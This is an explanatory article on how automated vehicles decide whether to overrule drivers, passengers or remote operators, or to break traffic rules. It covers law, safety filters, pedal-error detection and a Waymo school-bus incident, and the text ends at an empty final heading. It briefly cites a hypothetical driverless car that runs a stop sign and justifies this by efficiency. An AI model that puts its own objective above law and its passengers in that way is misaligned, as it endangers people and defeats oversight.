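# How autonomous vehicles decide to overrule human instructions or break traffic rules

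## What does a driving system have to decide, and who gives it instructions?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. Driverless taxis and shuttles run on such systems, and some private cars have one for use on particular roads. The system usually follows traffic rules and people's instructions. Sometimes it overrules, weakens or refuses an instruction that it has grounds to treat as wrong. At other times, nobody has given an instruction, but obeying a traffic rule that forbids a movement would be worse than breaking it.

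Overruling an instruction or breaking a traffic rule on purpose is different from doing so by mistake. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on machines that refuse commands, imagines a driverless car that runs a stop sign and then tells its horrified passenger that driving is optimised for efficiency. That car made a bad choice. A car that runs the same sign because its cameras missed it would look identical to a bystander, but it has made no choice about the rule, and the remedy is better detection.

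### Levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that UN vehicle rules refer to, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the equipment only assists the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a trade association's guide, gives traffic-jam assist as an example of Level 2. In a freeway jam, the car keeps its lane and its following distance while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take control at any time.

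From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help, but it works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system works without those restrictions.

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for questions of authority. Under the UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible for control. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A person in the driver's seat can therefore be the driver for one part of a trip and closer to a passenger for another.

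International law on these systems is still changing. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved regulations for fully autonomous driving, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global ones. They are not yet in force everywhere. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation on approving vehicles with an automated driving system, which will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

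### From sensing to steering

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second. Perception uses data from cameras and other sensors to detect lanes, signs, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects what the vehicle will do, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs combine several of these steps in one neural network.

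Traffic rules matter at every step of a driving system's decisions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods for incorporating them. A system that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign can't apply the rule about stopping. Prediction usually assumes that other drivers obey the law, which fails when one of them doesn't. One group of researchers therefore trained a network to flag drivers who were about to break a rule, which improved its predictions of illegal lane changes on highway data.

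Planning often has two layers. A behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre ("change lane to the left"), and a motion planner then computes the exact path and speed. In one design in the survey, the software looks up the rules that apply to the scene and removes every manoeuvre that would violate them, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. This keeps the vehicle lawful, but it means the planner never compares a forbidden manoeuvre with the alternatives. If no lawful option remains, another part of the system has to make the forbidden manoeuvre available again.

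### The judgments a trip requires

Choosing the route is the slowest decision. If a passenger asks for the railway station and a burst water main has closed the high street, for example, the software has to pick another way round. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task. People can therefore have wide control over where the vehicle goes without being able to direct how it drives.

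The system must next choose a manoeuvre, such as whether to follow a slow tractor or overtake it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, classifies this choice as a tactical function, along with choosing the speed and when to begin. Operational functions are the small corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that keep the vehicle in its lane or avoid a crash.

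A car can break a traffic rule by driving too cautiously. Prakken's study of Dutch law, *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, recounts how Californian police stopped a Google self-driving car for driving too slowly. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety, and this one was doing 24 mph at the head of a long queue. Following distance is difficult for a different reason, because the law may require only a "sufficient" gap. Manas and colleagues report that researchers who put the German rule into formal logic worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and a rule of thumb. Under that rule of thumb, the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h, so a car travelling at 100 km/h should leave 50 metres.

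A driving system has to know the right-of-way rules and be somewhat assertive when applying them. At a Dutch junction, drivers give way to traffic from the right, but a driver on an unpaved road gives way to one on a paved road, and everyone gives way to a tram. At an American four-way stop, the order of arrival matters, but a car that never edges forward may wait a long time because human drivers expect a little assertiveness.

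The system must also judge whether it should be driving at all. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers built it for. A system built for dry roads is clearly outside its domain in heavy rain. In other cases, the system cannot be sure whether it is still inside. Under the EU rules on automated parking, a vehicle that only appears to have left its domain, say because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it confirms that it is still inside.

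When a driving system cannot or should not continue, it has to decide where and how to stop. The resulting state, with the vehicle stopped in as safe a place as possible, is called the minimal risk condition. If a camera fails on a motorway, for example, stopping in a fast lane would be dangerous, but reaching the hard shoulder means driving a little further with a damaged sensor.

Finally, the system may ask a human. EU law provides for a stationary vehicle to propose a manoeuvre and wait for an operator to confirm it. Asking takes time, and the operator's answer can be wrong.

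### Who instructs the vehicle

A driver at the wheel can give instructions most directly, through the pedals and steering wheel. With an assistance feature, the driver is in charge throughout. With an ADS, authority depends on which mode is active, and the original 2022 EU text allowed vehicles with both manual and automated modes to switch between them only at a standstill. A system can hardly ignore a foot on the brake, but it doesn't have to treat every touch of the steering wheel as a deliberate instruction.

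A passenger in a driverless taxi is a customer who may choose or change the destination or ask to get out. She has no authority over speed, lane or right of way, though she may make requests about them.

Remote staff sit between the two. The European Commission sets out what a "remote intervention operator" may do, provided it is safe:

- activate or deactivate the system, or request a minimal risk manoeuvre (the manoeuvre that ends in the stopped state);
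- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle stands still;
- after such a stop, ask for a move at no more than 6 km/h to a better place nearby;
- change the itinerary or the stopping points.

The operator is not allowed to drive. The ADS performs the driving task throughout, so even after the operator confirms a manoeuvre, the ADS carries it out and can abandon it if conditions on the road ahead change.

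Unlike passengers and operators, police officers can change what the law requires at a given moment. Prakken shows that Dutch law sets an order of priority. Traffic signs outrank the general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and traffic lights outrank right-of-way signs. Instructions from authorised officials, who must be identifiable as such, outrank both signs and rules. If an officer orders a car to stop in the middle of a junction, the order overrides the ban on blocking junctions. A road worker with a stop paddle has similar power only where the law grants it, and a pedestrian who waves the car through has none, even if the advice is sensible.

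Signs and signals are also instructions, which the road authority issues in advance to everyone who passes. Their weakness is that the authority could not foresee every situation.

### Ways an instruction can be wrong

An instruction is erroneous if following it would cause harm or defeat the giver's purpose, given the facts at that moment. The remedy depends on what caused the error.

The person giving an instruction may be wrong about the facts. For example, a remote operator might confirm a left turn because the video feed does not show a cyclist that the vehicle's sensors have detected. The operator wants a safe turn, but turning now could hit the cyclist. Telling the operator about the cyclist will normally end the disagreement.

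People may also give harmful instructions even when they know the facts. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, arguing that the street is empty and that there are no cameras or police. He already knows the facts, so giving him more information won't change his mind, and the taxi must either comply or refuse. In another of their examples, a passenger wants to go off-road, which is safe for her but would damage the taxi.

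The person giving an instruction may also lack the authority to give it. A police officer can lawfully wave a car through a red light, but a stranger in a yellow jacket making the same gesture cannot. A car that obeys the stranger commits a violation and may enter the path of traffic that has a green light, so the system has to establish who is signaling. A stranger's signal can still be useful as a warning. Somebody waving frantically in front of a collapsed bridge has no authority over the car, but a system that treats the waving as evidence of danger will slow down anyway.

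Slavkovik and colleagues trace unsafe commands to human error, malicious intent and incomplete understanding of the situation. They borrow a series of tests from earlier robotics work for a machine to apply before it accepts a command. The machine checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to do it, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether obeying would violate a norm. The role test would let the system reject the command from the stranger in the yellow jacket, and the norm test would let it reject the U-turn. To reject the command from the operator who hasn't noticed the cyclist, the system must also predict what would happen if it obeyed, and for a vehicle that prediction is the largest part of evaluating a command.

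They also argue that a user may override the machine's refusal to break the law if he understands the violation and accepts liability for it, but that nobody may force the machine to endanger others. This scheme is plausible for robots in general. It fits a taxi less well, because many traffic offences are illegal precisely because they endanger others, and a passenger in the back seat cannot easily judge whether a particular offence would.

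### Exceptions and justified departures

A rule exception is a condition, written into law or software, under which a rule does not apply. Dutch drivers must keep right as far as possible, for example, but this rule does not apply in a motorway traffic jam. Exceptions like this are well suited to software. Prakken shows how to rewrite such rules to include their exceptions. The rewritten rule says that if the vehicle is on a public road and no listed exception holds, it must keep right.

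A justified departure is a decision to break an applicable rule because complying would be worse. Prakken gives the example of a driver who safely runs a red light to get a wounded person to hospital in time. The traffic code has no clause about wounded passengers, but under a general principle of Dutch law, a person may violate a criminal provision where this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

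The distinction between an exception and necessity matters for the design of a vehicle. Engineers can list exceptions in advance and test for each one, but necessity requires the system to compare harms in a situation that nobody listed. The logical techniques that Prakken reviews cannot recognise the need for a new exception unless somebody has already programmed it in. Lawyers could object that the two are less distinct than they seem. Prakken writes that the principle sets the red-light rule aside, which makes necessity sound like another exception, whereas Manas and colleagues treat it as a defence that justifies a violation.

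People also tolerate some breaches that are neither exceptions to the rules nor, in most cases, necessary, such as driving slightly over the speed limit in a line of cars all doing the same. Prakken concludes that legal rules should guide an autonomous system but not wholly govern it.

### A stalled van

One ordinary scene contains nearly all of these difficulties. A driverless car is travelling along a street with one lane in each direction, and a broken-down van is blocking its lane. The car has no room to pass on the kerb side, and it may not legally cross the solid centre line into the oncoming lane, which is clear only some of the time.

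The car can wait without breaking any rule about lines, but the van may stand there for an hour, a queue will form, and drivers behind may start to swing out round both vehicles. Dutch law also prohibits impeding traffic, so waiting may itself be illegal. The car can instead cross the line when the oncoming lane looks empty. Prakken lists almost exactly this manoeuvre, passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and no traffic is approaching, as illegal but socially acceptable. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that includes it as an exception, allowing the vehicle to cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle if it does so with caution. The two descriptions cannot both be true of the same road under the same law. If only the software contains the exception, the car's records will show a permitted manoeuvre that is still an offence under the traffic code.

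The system first has to determine correctly whether the van has broken down. If the van is just the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, pulling out to pass it is a mistake, and no argument about justified rule-breaking applies. If the van has broken down, software can quantify the choice between waiting and crossing, but the results depend on how far the sensors reach past the van.

Several people may try to direct the car. The passenger, late for a train, tells it to go round the van. A remote operator looks at the video and confirms a path across the line, but the van hides an approaching motorcycle from the camera. The van's driver beckons the car forward. He may have the better view, but he has no authority to suspend the line. On its face, the EU definition doesn't give the operator that authority either. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre, but doesn't have a police officer's power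 over traffic rules. If an officer waves the car across, the Dutch order of priority removes the legal obstacle, but the car still has to check for the motorcycle.

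## When should a car overrule the driver's own pedals and steering?

When a driver steers around a stalled van, turning the wheel is her instruction to the car. If a motorcycle is coming towards her, the car may have about a second to respond, which leaves no time to ask her a question and wait for the answer. To overrule her, the car has to weaken or block her steering while she is still turning the wheel.

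Engineers can design a car to let the human take control at any moment, whatever its software predicts, or to reduce or cancel an input that would cause a crash. Current law includes both designs, and some cars have to satisfy both at once.

### What the rules allow

The German Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), lets the driver overrule the car. Under Section 1a, a car that has both an automated driving function and a driver must let the driver take control manually or deactivate the function at any time. The driver may look away from the road while the function is driving, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks, or when she should notice that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

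Under the same Act, a passenger in a driverless vehicle may switch off the driving function at any time. The vehicle then stops by bringing itself to the minimal risk condition, rather than handing control to the passenger.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows the car to overrule the driver in an emergency. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. According to the introduction, the driver can always take over, but the detailed clauses set conditions. The driver can take control by steering with enough force for long enough or by braking harder than the system. Pressing the accelerator may also take control from the system, but it must not make the system breach the regulation's other requirements.

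Clause 6.3.6 is an exception to all of this. If the system detects an imminent collision risk due to the driver's input, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. A risk counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision. The system may also delay its own deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. The clause does not require suppression, so a manufacturer can build a system that never suppresses driver input. A system that does so must log the date, time and reason, which lets investigators tell whether the driver failed to steer or the system suppressed the steering.

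These provisions seem to conflict with the German Act, which requires that the driver be able to take control or deactivate the function "at any time". A system can meet the UN rules and still prevent the driver from doing either for a second or two. Section 1a applies only to functions that comply with the relevant international rules or hold a European type approval, so it would be odd to read it as banning what those rules permit, though a court could still take "at any time" literally.

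Automatic emergency braking usually corrects a driver who has done too little rather than the wrong thing. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), a warning phase comes directly before the braking phase, which gives the driver a chance to act. Under the UN lane keeping rules, switching off the automated function returns steering to the driver without switching off emergency braking or stability control.

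### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a component that passes a command through unless it leads to danger, and then changes it as little as possible. Many times a second, it goes through three steps:

1. It predicts the state (position, speed and direction) that the driver's input would produce.
2. It checks whether that state belongs to the safe set, which contains every state from which the car could still avoid a crash.
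3. If the state lies outside the safe set, it finds the smallest change to the input that keeps the car inside.

The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car driving at 54 km/h towards a wall five metres away hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time.

Braking for a stationary obstacle is the simplest case. If the car is travelling at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate a, the distance it needs is:

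d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 18.6 metres to stop: 4.5 metres before the brakes respond and 14.1 metres while braking. Once the gap shrinks to 18.6 metres, only full braking can prevent a collision, and the filter has to replace the driver's inputs. On the same assumptions, the collision risk becomes "imminent" in the UN sense at 27 metres, so the regulation lets a system act before full braking is needed.

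The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of grip. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 32.6 metres to stop. A filter still using 8 m/s² would not intervene until the obstacle was 18.6 metres away, and the car would hit it at about 38 km/h.

Waiting for the last moment gives the driver the most freedom, but the intervention is violent when it comes. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, designed a filter that acts earlier and more gently. They begin with a safety margin, which in their motor-racing application is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. They then define two functions:

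- V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from state x onwards if it drives as safely as possible.
- Q(x, u) is the same quantity if the car applies input u now and drives as safely as possible afterwards.

V is zero on the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. A last-resort filter leaves the driver alone while V is positive. At zero it switches to the input with the highest Q, without regard to what the driver was trying to do. The filter that Oh and colleagues propose instead solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

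choose the u closest to the driver's input, such that Q(x, u) ≥ γ·V(x)

The constant γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the fraction of the margin that the car must keep from one step to the next. With γ = 0.9, the car may lose at most a tenth of its current margin in each step, so the allowed loss shrinks as the car gets closer to danger.

In the braking case, V is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. For a driver travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, V is 11.4 metres. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second with γ = 0.9. Holding that speed would reduce V by 1.5 metres in the next tenth of a second, but the filter allows a reduction of only 1.14 metres. It therefore brakes at about 1.6 m/s², a fifth of full braking, assuming the brakes respond at once to such a gentle command. The filter starts correcting this driver at a gap of 33.6 metres, whereas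 a last-resort filter would wait until 18.6 metres and then brake fully.

### An experiment in a racing simulator

Frequent small corrections might annoy drivers more than rare large ones. Oh and colleagues tested this with 83 people, recruited mainly through their university, who drove a simulated BMW round the Silverstone circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals. The simulation included a slower Mazda for them to overtake.

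Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in an assigned condition, then five more without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. All of them knew they might receive AI assistance, so believing that a computer was helping could not by itself explain a difference between groups. Arrows on the screen showed the size and direction of each correction.

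Calculating V and Q exactly is practical only up to about six variables, and the software described each racing situation with 133. The team therefore trained neural networks to approximate the functions, which took more than three weeks. Both filters used the same approximation of Q, so comparing them shows the effect of how each one intervenes.

Drivers with the smooth filter almost never left the track or hit the other car, and they had significantly fewer such failures than unassisted drivers. The improvement came mainly from staying on the track, as the groups did not differ significantly in collisions. The smooth filter was not significantly safer than the last-resort one.

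The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter during 19.7%, but the smooth filter changed the driver's input much less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Its users reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than users of the last-resort filter. In this study, at least, people minded an abrupt loss of control more than frequent small corrections. Drivers' preferences also affect safety, because people switch off systems they dislike. Oh and colleagues mention that some drivers disable lane keeping assistance that bounces the car between the lane markings, even though it reduces lane departures.

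The study's evidence does not fully support Oh and colleagues' conclusion that their filter does not compromise the driver's agency compared with having no filter. On average, unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 29 people in one group and 25 in the other, the test could easily have missed a modest loss of agency.

The simulator was also easier to handle than a real road, with ideal weather, one opponent and no pedestrians. The software took its data from the game engine, whereas a real car has to rely on cameras and radar, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the filter performs when it is wrong about where the obstacles are. The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the learned functions are valid, which the team did not set out to prove. They also warn that long use might make drivers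 dependent on the filter and hold back their skills.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

A filter of this kind does not need to infer the driver's intentions, because it acts only on what the car is about to do. Systems for pedal errors, however, have to work out whether a driver pressing the accelerator meant to press the brake.

A driver who presses the accelerator when she means to brake is giving an instruction that defeats her own purpose. In *Variability in Circumstances Underlying Pedal Errors*, Jonas, Crump and colleagues (2018) examined the data recorders of four cars whose drivers had a foot on the accelerator, thought they were braking, and did not recognise their mistake. A warning to brake may not help a driver who thinks she is already braking, so the car has to override the accelerator.

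UN Regulation 175, which took effect on 23 June 2025 (United Nations, 2025), sets requirements for systems that intervene when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. Such a system detects an object in front of or behind the car and then prevents sudden acceleration, according to a UN announcement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024). The regulation applies only to passenger cars with automatic transmission. Japan proposed it because older drivers there are eight times as likely as other drivers to make this mistake. UNECE's *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) reports that, as of a meeting in May 2026, nobody had certified a vehicle under the regulation.

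Part of the difficulty is that drivers nearly always press the accelerator hard for a good reason, such as joining a motorway or climbing a ramp. Suppose that one hard press in 100,000 is an error. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of errors and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of intended presses. Over 100,000 hard presses, the detector will almost certainly catch the one error, but it will also block about 100 presses that the driver intended. The probability that a given intervention is right is:

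(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

That is about 1%, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of presses correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When driver errors are very rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

The figure of one in 100,000 is only an illustration. Researchers have measured the share of crashes that involve a pedal error, a different and presumably much larger quantity, since most hard presses don't end in a crash. Even that share is uncertain. Smith, Sherony and Gabler estimated it at 0.10% to 0.48%, depending on the dataset, in *Identification and Characterization of Pedal Misapplication Crashes Using National and State Datasets*, and thought this might be too low. Smith, Sherony and colleagues used pedal data instead of written crash reports in *Identifying Pedal Misapplication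 Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, and found evidence of pedal error in 4.6% of weighted crashes.

A detector is more likely to be right when it flags a press if it considers only situations where mistakes are likely. A hard press by a driver creeping towards a wall in a car park is far more likely to be a mistake than the same press on a slip road. The table shows how the same detector performs on 100,000 hard presses in settings where errors are more or less common.

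| Share of hard presses that are errors | Right interventions | Wrong interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 99 | about 100 |
| 1 in 100 | about 990 | about 99 |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. If the car's sensors can identify situations in which one hard pedal press in a hundred is a mistake, ten out of eleven interventions will be right.

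Pedal movement gives further clues, though none is decisive. In the crashes with recorder data, just over a quarter of the drivers pressed the accelerator to 99% or more of its travel, and just over an eighth pressed both pedals at once. A detector that triggered only when the accelerator was fully pressed could therefore miss most errors. It would also have little time to act, because in more than half the cases the collision was less than two seconds away when the error occurred. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* describes a driving-simulator study of another clue, how fast a driver moves a pedal and builds up force on it. If people normally press the brake and the accelerator differently, pressing the accelerator like a brake suggests a mistake.

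Every condition that prevents false alarms also makes the system miss some real pedal errors. Transport Canada (2026) compared the criteria in Regulation 175 with recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes and concluded that the regulation would not have required a system to intervene in any of them. An earlier UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects regulatory documents, puts the number at "only a few" of the 14. The sample is small, but the criteria miss most of the crashes on either count. The Canadian researchers plan to study obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, the speed of the pedal press, and tests for false alarms. Distance is a sensible place to start, because TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study*, a British review and analysis of crash data, reports that pedal errors happen throughout a drive, not only during parking or moving off.

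The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the car does when it detects a possible driver error. In *An Overview and Testing of Pedal Misapplication Systems*, Harrington, Takbhate and colleagues (2025) tested five cars by quickly pressing the accelerator in front of a stationary pedestrian dummy or vehicle target. They recorded whether each car limited its power, gave a warning or braked. Limiting power for two seconds in a car park is a minor nuisance, and a hundred such nuisances may be acceptable for each crash prevented, because some of those crashes could kill a pedestrian. The same two seconds could be fatal to a driver trying to clear a railway crossing, so a rule that limits power when a slow-moving car faces an obstacle needs an exception for places where standing still is dangerous.

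### Returning control just before a crash

Overruling a driver who presses the wrong pedal is easy to justify, because she wants the car to stop. It is harder to justify when she deliberately demands control and the software predicts that she will crash. In *Autonomes Fahren*, a German handbook on autonomous driving, Gerdes and Thornton examine this case using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to obey humans unless obedience would lead to someone being harmed. Every autonomous vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch that returned control to the driver, which puts obedience first. They ask whether a vehicle may ethically return control if it predicts an imminent collision that could injure someone. Commercial aircraft offer no settled precedent, since some designs give final authority to the pilot and others to the automation.

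The main reason to return control to the driver is her autonomy, which matters most when she acts deliberately and the risk falls on her. It matters much less when she pulls out to overtake and the risk falls on an oncoming motorcyclist. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver steers towards a parked car to avoid the child. Software that checks only whether her steering leads to a collision would resist it, even though she has chosen the lesser harm. To respect her choice, the software has to compare the harm on both paths.

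A car should be cautious about blocking any of the driver's controls because its sensors can be wrong. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the car can sense in every direction and probably detects objects in the dark better, while the human is better at interpreting what she sees. Either may be right when they disagree. Wrongly blocking the accelerator usually just delays the driver by a few seconds, but wrongly blocking the brake or the steering can cause the crash the system was meant to prevent. A system should therefore need much stronger evidence to block braking or steering than to block the accelerator. Clause 6.3.6 of the UN regulation applies the same test to every control.

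The strongest objection to returning control is that the driver may not be ready for it. Gerdes and Thornton question whether somebody who has been doing something else can understand the situation and choose the right steering and braking in time. Judging by the figures in the UN regulation, she often can't. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. But when the system asks the driver to take over, it normally gives her at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car itself. If a stationary obstacle first appears at the edge of the detection range, the car may reach it before the ten seconds are up. Leaving the driver to deal with such an obstacle would be irresponsible, and the regulation requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

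The driver may still grab the wheel without being asked. The car can let her drive while a filter blocks only the inputs that would make a crash unavoidable. It can also adjust for how alert she is. Under the UN rules, the system checks whether she is looking at the road or the mirrors, and the steering force she needs to take over depends on the result.

Under this compromise, a driver who turns the wheel and finds that the car doesn't follow may turn it further, and the car could lurch when the filter stops intervening. In the racing study, drivers with the last-resort filter found the assistance significantly less predictable than drivers with no filter did. A filter that takes the driver's input as its starting point reduces the problem, but she still needs to know immediately, probably through the wheel, that the car is holding back part of her input.

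## What should a driverless car do when remote staff give it a wrong answer?

A driverless car has no driver to overrule, but its software can send a question to remote staff when it can't interpret a scene. The car has usually stopped or slowed down by then, so it has a few seconds to check the answer, whereas a car resisting its driver's steering has a fraction of a second. But a wrong answer is hard to recognise because the software was already uncertain about the scene.

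### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a distant human answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle drives itself. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes and accelerates over a radio link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the American industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance.

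The vehicle normally starts the exchange. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern, where the robotaxi asks a remote assistant which lane they are meant to close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. She can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

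Remote assistants do not monitor particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven operators how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table shows what the seven companies let remote staff do and how their vehicles treat the staff's input, according to their replies.

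| Company | What the human may do | What the vehicle does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Does not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
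| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Accepts direct control only from a standstill, after checking the connection and its own condition |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Can use or reject the advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to carry out the guidance |

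Tesla is the exception in letting its staff drive the car remotely to move it out of an awkward position. Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had done this only in training.

Waymo adds in its reply that its software sometimes sends staff a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often staff step in.

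A vehicle can check some kinds of advice much more easily than others. If a remote assistant proposes a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the assistant supplies a fact, such as which lane the cones close, the car may detect nothing in its path that shows the answer is wrong, and it requested help because its own sensors had not settled the question.

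### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs on the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

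*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence of events. An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

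The Waymo moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles had now passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

This was a mistake rather than a deliberate departure from the law. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software rated passing the bus above obeying the law. It had stopped, as the law required, and then acted on a false statement.

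The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether she held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given her an outdated picture, but neither explanation fits well. Waymo requires all its assistants to have a driving licence, and those without an American one work in the Philippines, not Michigan. The Waymo had already stopped for the signals, and three cars had gone by, before it sent the question, so a lag of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden the signals. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions and a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

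The NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026 and had published nothing further on the event by September. Its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still showed the case as ongoing in June. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which points to 2027 or early 2028. The agency has also begun investigating an Austin case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The January event was one of about two dozen cases in Austin by that month, according to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. There was also a software recall in December 2025, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a further federal query.

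### The German duty to refuse

In the United States, companies promise that their vehicles can reject bad advice from remote staff, but no federal standard governs remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting, according to his office. Rules on these subjects would not by themselves require a vehicle to check the answers it receives.

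Section 1e(2) no. 5 of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to be able to check any manoeuvre set by its technical supervisor, the person who may release manoeuvres for the vehicle or deactivate it. If the manoeuvre would endanger other people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to the minimal risk condition.

The supervisor, like the vehicle, must check for danger. When the vehicle proposes an alternative manoeuvre, even one that breaks a traffic rule, she must release it only if the data let her judge the situation and it would not endanger road safety. The vehicle's keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including commands sent from outside, so an investigator can later tell whether the supervisor or the vehicle made the mistake.

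This rule might not have stopped the Waymo. The Austin assistant answered a factual question rather than setting a manoeuvre, and the software then decided to drive on. No. 5 does not cover that if read narrowly.

A broad reading would help only if the vehicle judged the danger on evidence other than the answer. If the software accepted "No" as final, it would treat the bus as an ordinary parked bus and the lane as clear. A safety filter like those that correct a driver's steering could make the same error, because it checks for an imminent collision, and stop arms protect children who have not yet stepped into the road. The software can reject such an answer only if it keeps its own estimate of whether the signals are active and combines that estimate with the assistant's answer.

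German law also lets the supervisor stop the vehicle at any time, although she cannot always make it drive. She can stop it by deactivating it, as a passenger can, and no clause lets the vehicle reject a deactivation based on its own assessment. The vehicle must also stop if the radio connection fails.

### How much a "no" should count

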